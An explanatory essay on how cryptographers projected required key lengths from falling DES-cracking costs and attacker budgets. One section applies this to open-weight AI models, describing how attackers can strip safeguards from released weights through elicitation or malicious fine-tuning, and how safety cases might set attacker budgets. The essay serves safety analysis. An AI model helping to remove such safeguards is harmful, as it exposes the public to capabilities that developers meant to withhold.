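# Key-length projections in cryptography and the future attacker budgets that open-weight AI models must withstand

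## Why must protection be measured against future attackers?

Key-length projections estimate how long a cryptographic key must be to resist future attackers. A message encrypted today may have to stay secret for thirty years, so whoever chooses the key length has to allow for the cheaper computers and better methods an eavesdropper will have by then. Developers who publish the weights of an AI model (the trained numbers that make it work) seem to face a similar problem, because anyone can download a copy, keep it, and return to it later with better tools.

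The Data Encryption Standard (DES) provides an unusually long record of how a fixed protection holds up over time. DES is a cipher, a procedure for scrambling data, that the US government adopted in 1977. A 56-bit key controls the scrambling, and anyone who has the key can reverse it. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker with a scrambled message can try them in turn until one produces readable text, which cryptographers call exhaustive search. On average, the attacker has to try half the keys. Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break a cipher with less work than people thought necessary, has not helped attackers much. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul found no published method substantially faster than trying every key. Breaking DES therefore takes about as much work as it did in 1977, but the price of doing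 that work has fallen.

### The price of breaking DES

Before the Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated the cost of a machine that could find a DES key. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls a first guess of 650 million dollars for a machine that would take a week. Their final estimate was 20 million dollars for a machine that would take a day. The design used a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond.

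The National Bureau of Standards, the agency behind DES, held a workshop in August 1976 on a machine to search for DES keys. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records that the industry's engineers doubted suitable chips would be available for about 10 dollars each. They estimated 50 dollars per chip and 72 million dollars for the whole machine. They thought 1990 was the earliest possible date and gave the project a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Diffie and Hellman still published their 20-million-dollar design in 1977, with an expected search time of 12 hours. A 1980 correction raised the search time to two days and the cost to 50 million dollars, closer to the engineers' estimate.

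The price of a key-search machine then fell. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a design, first presented in 1993, for a machine that would cost 1 million dollars and find a key in 3.5 hours on average, using only mature technology. That design was not built, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties organisation, built the first publicly known machine in 1998.

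Later accounts disagree about the cost and speed of EFF's machine, mostly because they count different things. EFF's *Overview*, a chapter of the book that published the design, gives a budget of 210,000 dollars, with 130,000 for materials and 80,000 for labour. The 130,000 dollars in Lenstra and Verheul's list is therefore probably the materials alone, although Lenstra's *Key Lengths* describes the same sum as including design. The 200,000 dollars in Smart and Thomé's *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2021) is the rounded total for the whole project. The final cost may have been slightly above 210,000 dollars, because the budget predates the finished machine and EFF said at the launch only that the cost was below 250,000 dollars. A page on the site of the chip company Rambus attributes most of the expense to one-time research and design, which does not fit EFF's split between materials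 and labour.

The speeds are easier to reconcile. The machine won a public contest in July 1998 after 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. It was lucky to find the key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would cover half of them and take about 114 hours at that rate, close to the 112 hours that Lenstra and Verheul give. The 22 hours in Smart and Thomé comes from another contest, in January 1999, when according to EFF (1999) the machine worked alongside nearly 100,000 PCs on the Internet.

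In 2006 a university group built a successor from 120 FPGAs, cheap chips that the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Kumar, Paar and colleagues, in *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, put its cost below 10,000 dollars and its average search below nine days. Later, attackers could rent computers instead of building a machine. Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths*, ran a tiny fraction of the search on computers rented from Amazon and extrapolated that finding one key as fast as possible would cost 14,790 dollars, or 5,865 dollars if the attacker was willing to take three years. Smart and Thomé report that by 2018 the fast search cost 4,500 dollars, only because Amazon had cut its prices.

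The last column of the table gives the machine's price multiplied by the days it needs to find one key, a measure from Lenstra's chapter. The measure works because the search can be split perfectly across hardware, so doubling the hardware halves the time.

| Year | Attack | Price in dollars | Average time | Dollar-days per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Design on paper | 20 million | 12 hours | 10 million |
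| 1980 | Same design, corrected | 50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| 1993 | Design on paper | 1 million | 3.5 hours | 150,000 |
| 1998 | 1993 design, updated | 1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1998 | Working machine | 210,000 | 112 hours | 980,000 |
| 2006 | Working machine | under 10,000 | under 9 days | under 90,000 |
| 2012 | Rented computers | 14,790 per key | as fast as possible | does not apply |
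| 2018 | Rented computers | 4,500 per key | as fast as possible | does not apply |

The column does not fall steadily. EFF's working machine was more than six times as expensive, per unit of attack, as the paper design from five years earlier. Kleinjung and colleagues remark that special-purpose designs always turn out harder to get working than their inventors expect, which may be part of the reason.

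It makes more sense to compare paper designs with each other, and rented searches with each other. Between 1980 and 1998 the paper designs became about 4,000 times cheaper, which gives a doubling time (the time in which a given sum buys twice as much attack) of 18 months. Starting from the uncorrected 1977 figure instead gives 29 months. For the rented search, the doubling time was about three and a half years between 2012 and 2018. Attacks clearly became cheaper, but the estimated rate depends a good deal on which attacks one counts and which starting point one uses.

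The large fall in these figures is in the entry price, the least an attacker must spend to get a single key, which determines who can attack at all. Diffie told the 1976 workshop that each key would cost about 5,000 dollars, less than Amazon's price in 2012, but that was an average over all the keys a 20-million-dollar machine would find in years of constant use. In 1976 Diffie was worried about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. He later noted that Wiener's machine would have fitted unnoticed into one director's budget at a telecommunications laboratory. EFF reckoned that most companies and tens of thousands of individuals could afford its machine.

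The prices in the table also cover only published attacks. Lenstra and Verheul assume that unpublished attacks are years ahead of published ones, so the table is better read as an upper limit on what the best-equipped attacker had to pay.

### Bits and security levels

Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of possible keys, because each old key can now be followed by a 0 or a 1. Adding eight bits multiplies the work of searching them by 256. William Crowell, then deputy director of the NSA, got this arithmetic wrong in 1997 testimony to a committee of Congress, which EFF reprints. Volunteers with 78,000 computers had just taken 96 days to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key, and Crowell said the same effort would need 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. The correct figure is 96 days times 256, or about 67 years. Crowell's estimate also assumed that the attacker would use ordinary computers,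 and a year later EFF showed how much faster custom chips could search for a key.

Cryptographers say a system has security level n if the best known attack takes about 2 to the power n basic steps. DES, for example, has level 56. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits, and Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that breaking one 128-bit key would cost roughly 10²⁶ dollars.

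A security level is the number of steps an attack takes, regardless of what each step costs. DES could therefore keep its level of 56 while the minimum cost of breaking it fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand. Lenstra distinguishes the effect of cheaper computing, which weakens every system at the same pace, from cryptanalytic progress, which lowers the security level itself. Cryptanalytic progress usually affects only one type of system and doesn't follow an industry schedule.

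For DES, key length and security level are the same number, but in other systems they can differ. DES is a symmetric cipher, so sender and receiver share one secret key. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps a second, private key for decrypting. The two keys are mathematically related, so an attacker can try to work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, this means splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. RSA keys must be much longer than symmetric keys because there are far faster ways to find those factors than trying every candidate. Lenstra gives the example of an 80-bit symmetric key and a 1024-bit RSA key, which may offer comparable security. Smart and Thomé describe breaking 128-bit RSA as an undergraduate project.

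### Protection that nobody can renew

Protection must anticipate future attackers because a secret's owner cannot always upgrade it later. The owner can switch to a new cipher for future messages, but this does not protect copies that an eavesdropper has already recorded. When EFF's machine appeared, Diffie pointed to two decades of DES traffic, an unknown part of it stored on disks and tapes, and concluded that all of it was now vulnerable. Stored data can pose the same problem where outsiders may gain access to it.

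Protection must therefore be measured over its protection lifetime, the period during which an attack must remain infeasible, starting on the day someone applies the protection. Suppose someone encrypted a document with DES in 1977 and needed to keep it secret for thirty years. At the time, the cheapest published design for a machine that could find the key within a day would have cost 20 million dollars to build, and it existed only on paper. By 2006, before the thirty years were up, a working machine that cost under 10,000 dollars could find the key in under nine days on average, so a key that had been adequate in 1977 no longer protected the document.

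The remedy is a security margin, difficulty beyond what attackers can manage now, to cover both growth and error. EFF reports that in 1996 seven cryptographers recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate protection and at least 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. The extra 15 bits allow for attackers' capacity to double every 16 months over those twenty years. Lenstra and Verheul later turned this sort of reasoning into a general model that gives a key length for any chosen year.

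At the 1976 workshop, Henry McDonald of Bell Laboratories described a 4-million-dollar machine that would need nine years to try every key. He noted that chips were improving tenfold every four years, so a similar machine built eight years later would need about a month. Diffie and Hellman wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits, but the manufacturers said that 56 bits was about the limit for a single chip and that a longer key could mean a delay of one or two years. According to Meissner, one participant thought the technology was changing too fast for anyone to project more than a few years ahead. That was a fair point about forecasting, but it seems to favor a longer key, because a designer who cannot forecast the attacker's resources needs more margin.

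### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and repair faults for everyone at once. It gives up those controls when it publishes the weights, and later fixes reach only those who choose to install them.

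Attackers can work on their copy of a model through elicitation or malicious fine-tuning. Elicitation means getting a model to show capabilities that ordinary use does not bring out, through clever prompting, added tools, more computing time per answer or further training. Malicious fine-tuning is further training of released weights to remove safeguards or strengthen a harmful capability. Tse and colleagues note that a single modified copy can spread to many users. Published weights are in this respect more exposed than DES traffic, because one group's work on a model can help every later attacker, while each new DES key required a new search.

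Attackers can strip out a model's safeguards, so a developer cannot rely heavily on them to show that a release is safe. The developer could instead make an inability claim, which states that the model cannot give meaningful help with a specified harm, such as making a biological weapon, even after an attacker has modified it. This claim would normally be part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case could also include an argument about marginal risk, the risk that the release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools.

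An inability claim must specify an attacker budget, meaning the money, compute, data, skill and time that the attacker is assumed to spend. If testers spend 10,000 dollars trying to draw out a capability and fail, they learn something about attackers with that sum and that year's methods, but less about what the same sum could do five years later. The DES prices show how to restate a later budget in earlier terms. A search that cost 14,790 dollars in 2012 could be rented for 4,500 dollars in 2018, so an attacker with 4,500 dollars in 2018 had an effective budget of 14,790 dollars in 2012 terms. For a model, the effective budget is what the attacker's result would have cost with the prices and methods available on release day.

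The largest open-weight models currently have some protection from their size, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore see this risk as concentrated among well-resourced attackers, as one could have said of the risk to DES in 1976.

In both fields, the defender acts once, while the attacker keeps the material and can wait. Treating an inability claim like a key length is still only a proposal to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt that the cryptographers' solution carries over. A wrong DES key produces gibberish and the right one produces the message, whereas people can disagree about whether a model's answers amount to meaningful help. Nobody can count the steps to a hidden capability the way they can count the 2⁵⁶ possible DES keys. Every DES message also has a key, so a large enough budget is certain to find it. A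 model may not contain the dangerous knowledge at all, in which case an attacker would have to add it, and the cost of doing so may have little to do with the weights the developer released.

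## How did Lenstra and Verheul turn a date into a key length?

Lenstra and Verheul wanted a company to be able to choose a year and look up a key length that would protect its data until then. Advice on key sizes already existed, but it was scattered across research papers and vendors' documentation, and readers often could not tell what it was based on. Smart and Thomé call Lenstra and Verheul's paper, published in short form in 2000 and in full in 2001, the first systematic attempt to measure how hard different systems are to break.

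The recommendations are for commercial users who need protection over the next 20 to 30 years, although the printed table runs to 2050. In the slides of a talk on the model, Lenstra and Verheul showed a table that stopped at 2040 and said they included such distant years because people asked for them, not because they thought it reasonable.

Lenstra and Verheul fixed their assumptions and collected running times from real attacks before they computed any key lengths. The slides list a further step, adjusting the assumptions until the results look acceptable, with a note that they did not carry it out. Leaving the assumptions alone mattered commercially, because longer keys slow RSA down much more than they slow some of its competitors. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions can replace it and run the calculation again.

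### Four inputs

The model has four inputs: life span, security margin, computing environment and cryptanalysis. The life span is how long protection must last. Users choose it, since it depends on their data.

The security margin is harder to specify. Lenstra and Verheul express it as the year until which the user was willing to trust DES. A user who picks 1982 accepts a key that is as hard to break as a 56-bit key was with the computers and budgets of 1982. The calculation then gives the key length that will be equally hard for attackers to break in 2026, or in whatever year the user chooses.

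Lenstra and Verheul based their margin on trust in DES because DES was familiar and many companies could say when they had stopped using it. They rejected a multiple of the published record, such as a key a million times harder to break than the largest one broken in public, because the million is arbitrary and some systems had no useful record to multiply. Trust in DES also accounts for attackers who do only part of the work. A search through one percent of the keys has a one percent chance of success, and anyone who relied on DES had accepted that risk.

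They also thought it naive to assume that the published record was the best anyone could do. They report that after Wiener presented his million-dollar DES machine at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85 percent of the price. A mailing-list post, *2048-bit RSA keys*, by someone who worked on EFF's DES machine, makes a similar argument about RSA. EFF had found that the academics' designs for DES machines basically worked, and the post infers that secret agencies have probably built factoring machines at least as good as the published designs. Neither is strong evidence, since the story is second-hand and the post extrapolates from DES, a simpler problem. But overestimating secret attackers merely leaves users with longer keys than they need.

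The same reasoning explains why Lenstra and Verheul call their sizes lower bounds, meaning that users should not choose shorter keys. Where they were unsure how much work an attack would take, they mostly chose a low estimate, which makes keys look weaker than they are and the recommended length too large.

The default year of trust in DES is 1982. The US government planned to review DES every five years from 1977, so Lenstra and Verheul assume that it was good enough for commercial use until the first review. They do not regard the best public design of the time, the $50 million machine, as a serious threat to businesses, but they add that certain organisations could have built it even then. The default therefore does not account for well-funded government agencies.

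For the computing environment, Lenstra and Verheul start from Moore's law, which says that the density of components on a chip doubles every 18 months. They restate it in terms of price, so that a dollar buys twice as much computing power and memory every 18 months, or about 100 times as much in ten years. Prices could keep falling even if chips stopped improving. They also assume that attackers' budgets double every ten years, because the US gross national product had grown at roughly that rate, from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $7,269 billion in 1995 (not adjusted for inflation).

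Lenstra and Verheul checked their 18-month doubling time against DES-cracking machines, with mixed results. Scaling the 1980 design forward to 1993 predicts that a million dollars would buy a six-hour search, and Wiener's design needed 3.5 hours. Scaling the 1980 design to 1998 predicts 4.6 hours for a machine that cost as much as EFF's, but EFF's machine needed 112. The cryptographer Paul Kocher told them that EFF's project was too small to be efficient, and that doubling its budget would have quadrupled its performance.

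The last input is cryptanalysis. Lenstra and Verheul assume no progress against symmetric ciphers. DES had held up well, and if somebody found a flaw in another cipher, they expect users would switch to a sound one. For RSA, they assume attacks become twice as effective every 18 months, on top of the gains from cheaper computing. Over the previous 25 years, better factoring methods had helped attackers about as much as better hardware. They list more than a dozen such improvements in factoring since the early 1970s and expect more.

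### The symmetric formula

Let s be the year until which the user trusted DES, y the year until which protection must last, m the number of months in which computing per dollar doubles, and b the number of years in which budgets double. Computing per dollar then doubles 12/m times a year and budgets double 1/b times a year. Since one more bit doubles the work of a search, the key needs one extra bit for each doubling:

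key length = 56 + (y − s)(12/m + t/b) − log₂(v)

The switch t is normally 1. Setting it to 0 means that attackers' computing power doubles every m months whatever it costs, so budgets no longer matter separately. The last term corrects for the cipher's speed. A cipher that runs v times slower than DES takes v times longer to search, so one that runs at half the speed of DES can use a key one bit shorter. By default v is 1, so the term disappears.

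With the defaults, the required key length grows by 12/18 + 1/10, or about 0.767, bits a year. Over the 44 years from 1982 to 2026, that comes to 33.7 bits. Adding this to the starting 56 bits gives 89.7, which Lenstra and Verheul round up to 90 bits for protection until 2026.

Lenstra and Verheul measure the work of an attack in Mips years. One Mips year is the amount of computation a VAX 11/780, a computer from 1977, could do in a year. Breaking DES takes about 500,000 Mips years, so they treat that amount as out of reach for attackers in 1982. For 2026, they put the amount out of reach at 7 × 10¹⁵ Mips years, 14 billion times as much.

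The change in cost is much smaller. The table lists a hardware cost of at least $40 million for a one-day attack in 1982 and $841 million for one in 2026. All of that increase comes from the assumed growth in budgets, because the longer key exactly offsets the fall in computing prices.

### A second rate for RSA

The fastest published method for factoring an RSA number is the number field sieve. The time it needs for a number n grows roughly in proportion to

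L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

This grows far more slowly than a search through all keys, so each additional bit of RSA buys much less security than an additional bit of a symmetric key. The formula does not give an actual running time, so Lenstra and Verheul tie it to one measured result. In August 1999 a team factored a 512-bit RSA number with less than 10,000 Mips years of work. If W(y) is the number of Mips years out of reach in year y, and r is the number of months in which factoring methods become twice as effective, an RSA key of k bits is long enough when

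L(2^k) / L(2^512) ≥ W(y) × 2^(12(y − 1999)/r) / 10,000

The left side is how much harder the k-bit key is to break than the 512-bit one, and the right side is how much harder it needs to be. Improvements in methods count only from 1999, because the 512-bit result already reflects everything attackers had learned by then.

For 2026, cheaper computing and larger budgets alone require a key 7 × 10¹¹ times harder to break than the 512-bit one. Twenty-seven years of better attack methods double the required difficulty another 18 times, a factor of about 262,000. Together they require a key about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ times harder to break, which means at least 2236 bits. Without the improvement in methods, about 1530 bits would be enough.

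To check the second rate, Lenstra and Verheul replaced the 1999 result with a factorisation from 1988 and then with one from 1994. The recommended sizes hardly changed, which suggests that the 18-month rate fit the preceding decade well.

| Protection until | Symmetric | RSA, equal computation | RSA, equal equipment cost | Elliptic curve, no progress | Elliptic curve, progress as for RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
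| 2002 | 72 | 1028 | 768 | 135 | 139 |
| 2020 | 86 | 1881 | 1472 | 161 | 188 |
| 2026 | 90 | 2236 | 1792 | 170 | 205 |
| 2040 | 101 | 3214 | 2656 | 191 | 244 |

All lengths are in bits. Elliptic-curve systems are public-key systems that rely on a different mathematical problem from RSA. Attacks on well-chosen ones had hardly improved, but some researchers thought the field was too young to trust. Lenstra and Verheul didn't take a side. They gave a column for each view, and readers can interpolate between the two. They admitted that a real advance in attacks might well be fatal to these systems, in which case neither column would help.

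### Equal computation or equal cost

Most of the table uses computational equivalence, meaning that breaking any key in a row takes about the same number of Mips years. Two keys are cost equivalent if the equipment to break either in a given time costs the same. The two measures differ because some kinds of computation are much cheaper than others. Attackers can use simple custom chips against DES, but Lenstra and Verheul thought such chips were unlikely to make a noticeable difference to factoring, so they assumed that attackers would need PCs to break RSA.

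Lenstra and Verheul compared costs by pricing a stripped-down PC at 100 dollars. At that price, enough PCs to do a million Mips years of work in one day would have cost 81 million dollars in 1999. DES hardware for the same work would have cost about 31,000 dollars, some 2,600 times less. An RSA key can therefore take 2,600 times less computation to break than a symmetric key and still cost an attacker as much. Symmetric-key requirements grow by that factor in about 15 years. RSA requirements do so in eight, because factoring methods improve along with attackers' computing power. The cost-equivalent RSA key for 2026 is thus the ordinary one for 2018, which has 1771 bits, or 1792 after rounding up to a multiple of 32.

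The key length depends on the assumed price of a PC. The 2026 key would need 1881 bits at 10 dollars per PC and 1664 bits at 1,000 dollars. Newspaper advertisements offered complete PCs for anything from nothing to 450 dollars, and volunteers had lent theirs to public code-breaking projects for free. Lenstra and Verheul preferred computational equivalence because they could calculate it without deciding what an attacker pays for a computer. They warned readers to be very skeptical of the factor of 2,600.

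Silverman (2000), writing from RSA Laboratories, part of RSA Security, answered the short version of Lenstra and Verheul's paper in *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths*. Silverman accepted their equivalent key sizes in purely computational terms but thought it was wrong to ignore memory. By Silverman's estimate, factoring a 1024-bit number takes 7 million times as long as factoring a 512-bit one and 2,650 times as much memory, or about 170 gigabytes in each of a huge number of machines. Assuming a budget of $10 million and memory at 50 cents a megabyte, Silverman equated an 80-bit symmetric key with a 760-bit RSA key. Lenstra and Verheul's rules give about 900 bits at equal cost and 1220 at equal computation.

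Lenstra and Verheul replied that memory would not hold the attacker back, because the number field sieve needs memory only in proportion to the square root of its running time, and their version of Moore's law has memory growing as fast as computing power. Silverman's own figures support the arithmetic. If both double every 18 months, machines will have 2,650 times as much memory after 17 years, but will need 34 years to become 7 million times faster. The main disagreement was over whether memory would keep up. Silverman pointed out that the connection between processor and memory had become only about ten times faster since 1977, and doubted that ordinary buyers would ever want machines with that much memory.

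### Lenstra's shorter version

In 2004, Lenstra replaced most of these settings with a single threshold, measured in dollar-days (equipment price times running time). He considered a system adequately protected until a given year if breaking it in that year would take about 40 million dollar-days. He derived this figure from the 1980 DES design, which required 100 million dollar-days. Falling prices reduced that to 40 million by 1982.

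Lenstra assumes that the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months, so a symmetric key needs one more bit every 18 months:

security level = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

For 2026 this gives 85.3, or 86 bits after rounding up, compared with 90 in the earlier table. The figure is lower because it leaves out growth in attackers' budgets. Lenstra and Verheul had called the effect of that growth very small, and it adds only a tenth of a bit a year. Over 44 years, however, it multiplies an attacker's budget by 21, from 40 million dollars to 841 million.

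For RSA, falling prices and better methods together halve the cost of an attack every nine months, which Lenstra calls the double Moore factoring law. He estimated from published hardware designs that factoring a 1024-bit number would cost at most 400 million dollar-days in 2004. That would fall to 40 million in two and a half years, so 1024-bit keys would be adequate until 2006. For protection until 2030 he recommended 2064 bits, or 1698 bits on the more optimistic assumption that the cost of factoring rises faster with the size of the number. The earlier table gives 2493 bits for 2030 at equal computation and 2016 bits at equal cost.

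He also showed that the correction for a cipher's speed rarely matters. By this formula, a 128-bit key should last until 2090, and a cipher a million times faster than DES would bring that date forward by only 30 years. Giry and Bulens (2020) present the 2004 formulas in their online calculator, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, as the easier version to understand because users set fewer parameters.

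### The choice of 1982

Silverman was baffled by the conclusion that 1024-bit RSA keys should be safe only until 2002. He wrote that it depended on treating DES as vulnerable in 1982, although nobody broke it until 1997. In the full paper, Lenstra and Verheul replied that they used 1982 as the date when a user's trust in DES ended, without implying anything about when DES became breakable. A responsible user stops relying on a system well before believing that anyone can break it. Their table therefore means only that, until 2002, a 1024-bit key should offer as much security as DES offered in 1982.

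This answers Silverman's reading of the date, but it doesn't show that 1982 is the right one. The date of a planned review is weak evidence that DES was still adequate. Lenstra also infers broad agreement that DES was adequate from the number of organisations that adopted it, but companies may have adopted it simply because it was the standard. Diffie and Hellman had thought 56 bits too short from the start. Lenstra calls the choice subjective.

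Users who disagree about how long DES could be trusted can change the year. Under the 2001 formula, someone who trusted DES until 1990 would need 84 bits for 2026, and someone who trusted it until 1997 would need 79. In the 2004 version, moving the date to 1990 lowers the attack cost that counts as adequate protection from 40 million dollar-days to 1 million. Someone must judge how much protection was enough in one year before the formula can be used to calculate the equivalent for another.

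### Figures more exact than the estimates

A recommendation of 2236 bits looks far more exact than it can be. Lenstra and Verheul fully agreed with this criticism and called their method back-of-the-envelope engineering. They printed the raw numbers anyway because they would have had to round RSA lengths up in larger steps than the others, which readers might have seen as a bias against RSA. They also did not want to encourage the common but mistaken belief that RSA lengths must be multiples of 32 or some higher power of two. They gave a value for every year because they expected that if the table skipped years, some users would interpolate between rows instead of taking the next one up.

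These are reasons for printing the table this way, but they don't show how large the error might be. Changing an input gives a rough estimate. If computing per dollar doubled every 24 months instead of every 18, the 90 bits for 2026 would become 83. If it doubled every 12 months, they would become 105. For a symmetric key, a wrong starting year shifts every later recommendation by the same number of bits, while a wrong rate causes a larger error the further ahead one looks.

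### Whether past rates continue

Lenstra and Verheul say their key sizes hold if current trends persist, and that they do not aim to predict the future. They describe their 18-month doubling time for computing power as a compromise between people who expected Moore's law to end around 2012 and others who thought it too pessimistic for large machines. Silverman was willing to rely on Moore's law for about ten years, since technologies tend to improve slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again.

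Silverman and the pair disagreed more sharply about factoring methods. Silverman extrapolated only from existing algorithms and argued that one of the two main stages of the number field sieve was already close to the theoretical optimum. Lenstra and Verheul saw the methods of 1999 as work in progress. Silverman also drew a straight line through the record factorisations since 1970 and projected that a 768-bit number would be factored in 2019 and a 1024-bit number around 2037. He allowed that a 768-bit number might be factored in about ten years, and a team did factor one in December 2009.

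Projecting RSA so far ahead is also difficult because the formula for L(n) leaves out a correction that shrinks as numbers get larger, and nobody knows exactly how fast. Smart and Thomé warn that one measured factorisation is a weak basis for extrapolating to another size. Lenstra and Verheul acknowledge that, for much larger numbers, leaving out the correction makes factoring look harder than it is. Their RSA sizes should therefore be slightly larger than printed, an exception to their practice of erring on the safe side. They made no adjustment because they thought the effect was minor.

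Lenstra gives a reason to trust the projected rate of hardware improvement more than the projected rate of cryptanalytic progress. Moore's law may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it influences the steady improvements needed to sustain it, and nothing similar governs cryptanalysis. Lenstra assumes steady progress in cryptanalysis because he sees no reason to expect the research community to change much, but he calls any prediction of security levels more than a few decades ahead wishful thinking.

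A measure without dates would avoid some of this. In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé proposed, half in jest, rating a system by how much water the energy needed to break it could bring to the boil. Breaking a 90-bit symmetric key would take enough energy to bring Lake Geneva to the boil. This conveys the size of the task better, but it describes the attacks and machines of one moment. They concede in a footnote that Moore's law keeps lowering the energy required, so someone who must keep a secret until 2050 still needs a forecast.

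The assumption of no progress against symmetric ciphers also has a weakness, because it relies on users replacing a cipher once somebody finds a flaw. Replacing the cipher does not protect published model weights or data already in storage, and Lenstra concedes that nobody can fully guarantee long-term protection for such data.

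## How do ECRYPT and NIST allow for richer attackers and longer lifetimes?

Lenstra and Verheul's formula has no setting for who the attacker is, so a company that fears an intelligence agency more than a competitor can only pick an earlier year in which it stopped trusting DES. An earlier paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), gave each kind of attacker a budget and calculated how long a key must be to resist that attacker. ECRYPT, a European research network, later based its recommendations on that paper's table. The US standards agency, NIST, instead publishes dates on which government users must stop relying on each level of protection.

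### Attackers sorted by budget

The 1996 report followed a one-day meeting in Chicago supported by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. US policy at the time generally limited encryption in exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students had recently found such a key in a few days, using idle computers at their school.

An attacker's budget determines the kind of hardware they can use as well as the amount. A hacker with no money could borrow idle time on ordinary computers. A few hundred dollars bought an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, which tested 30 million DES keys a second. A custom chip cost $10 and tested 200 million keys a second, but designing it cost so much that it made sense only for large orders. Dollar for dollar, custom chips searched about 130 times faster than FPGAs.

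| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | almost nothing | borrowed computer time | infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGAs or custom chips | 19 days or 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGAs or custom chips | 13 hours or 6 minutes | 70 |
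| Intelligence agency | $300 million | custom chips | 12 seconds | 75 |

The key lengths in the last column give different amounts of protection against each attacker. The small business would need 278 days to find a 55-bit key, and the agency would need about 70 days to find a 75-bit key. The corporate department would need most of a year to find a 60-bit key with FPGAs but only two days with custom chips, so 60 bits looks too short for that row. Blaze and colleagues accepted 70 days against the agency because its machine would find only five keys a year, at about $19 million each, and few victims would be worth that much.

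They also considered why anyone would spend $300 million on such a machine. The expense would be hard to justify for a single target, but DES was used worldwide. They estimated that a custom machine searching constantly for three years would find DES keys for $38 each.

In the table, doubling an attacker's budget adds one bit to the key length needed, as do 18 months of Moore's law. The agency has 30,000 times the small business's budget, which adds 15 bits, the same as about 22 years of Moore's law. Custom chips add another seven bits. The table puts the two attackers 20 bits apart instead of 22 because its figure for the agency assumes a shorter period of protection.

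Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for 20 years of protection. They expected computing power per dollar to double about 13 times in that period, so they added 14 bits to the 75 needed in 1995 and rounded up. The 20 years had to cover both the time that equipment stays in use and the time that its secrets matter. They also calculated backwards that a 75-bit key in 1995 corresponds to a 61-bit key in 1975, so by this standard DES was five bits too short when the government proposed it.

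All these lengths assume that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. Blaze and colleagues noted that cryptographers regard this as a "rash assumption" and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long.

### Twelve more years of Moore's law

ECRYPT II, the second phase of the European network, published yearly advice with EU funding. Its *ECRYPT2 Yearly Report on Algorithms and Keysizes (2008-2009)*, dated 27 July 2009, started from the 1996 table and first compared it with attacks carried out or designed since then.

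The comparison showed that the table erred in both directions. In late 1999 a small team found a 48-bit DES key in about three weeks by running the search as a screen saver on ordinary computers, whereas the table, adjusted for Moore's law, predicts that a hacker would need about a year. For an attacker with EFF's budget in 1998, it predicts two days for a 61-bit key. ECRYPT II calculated that EFF's machine would have needed about a month and called the table slightly conservative. But that calculation is based on the 22-hour search, in which nearly 100,000 PCs helped the machine. At the machine's own average of 112 hours for a 56-bit key, a 61-bit key would have taken about five months. The table therefore overestimated what EFF's money could buy by a factor of about 75, or six bits.

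A machine designed on paper in 2006 came closer to the table's estimate. Its designers expected $33 million to buy a machine that could find an 80-bit key in a month in 2010, while the table implies a third of the cost and twice the time.

ECRYPT II concluded that the table was still reasonable. It kept the budgets the same and added about eight bits to every row, one for each 18 months from 1996 to 2008. It also added a row for hackers who spread malicious software and use their victims' computers. It estimated what such a hacker could do from a figure of 2⁸⁵ operations a year for the whole Internet. A worm on 0.1 to 1 percent of all machines, using less than 1 percent of each processor to stay hidden, could find a key of 56 to 64 bits in about a day.

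The network revised the table again in the edition of 30 September 2012, ECRYPT II's *ECRYPT2 Yearly Report on Algorithms and Keysizes (2011-2012)* (2012).

| Attacker | Budget | 1996 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with a PC | none | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Hacker with a PC or FPGA | up to $400 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| Hacker using malware | none | not listed | 62 | 77 |
| Small organisation | $10,000 | 55 | 64 | 69 |
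| Medium organisation | $300,000 | 60 | 68 | 69 |
| Large organisation | $10 million | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 | 84 | 84 |

These are minimum lengths in bits, and they protect data for only a few months. The 2012 edition suggested adding five bits to account for graphics cards, which search much faster than ordinary processors, and the minimums in the first two rows and for the small organisation each rose by five. It also raised the allowance for malware from eight bits to 20. One worm, Conficker, had controlled 12 million PCs at its height.

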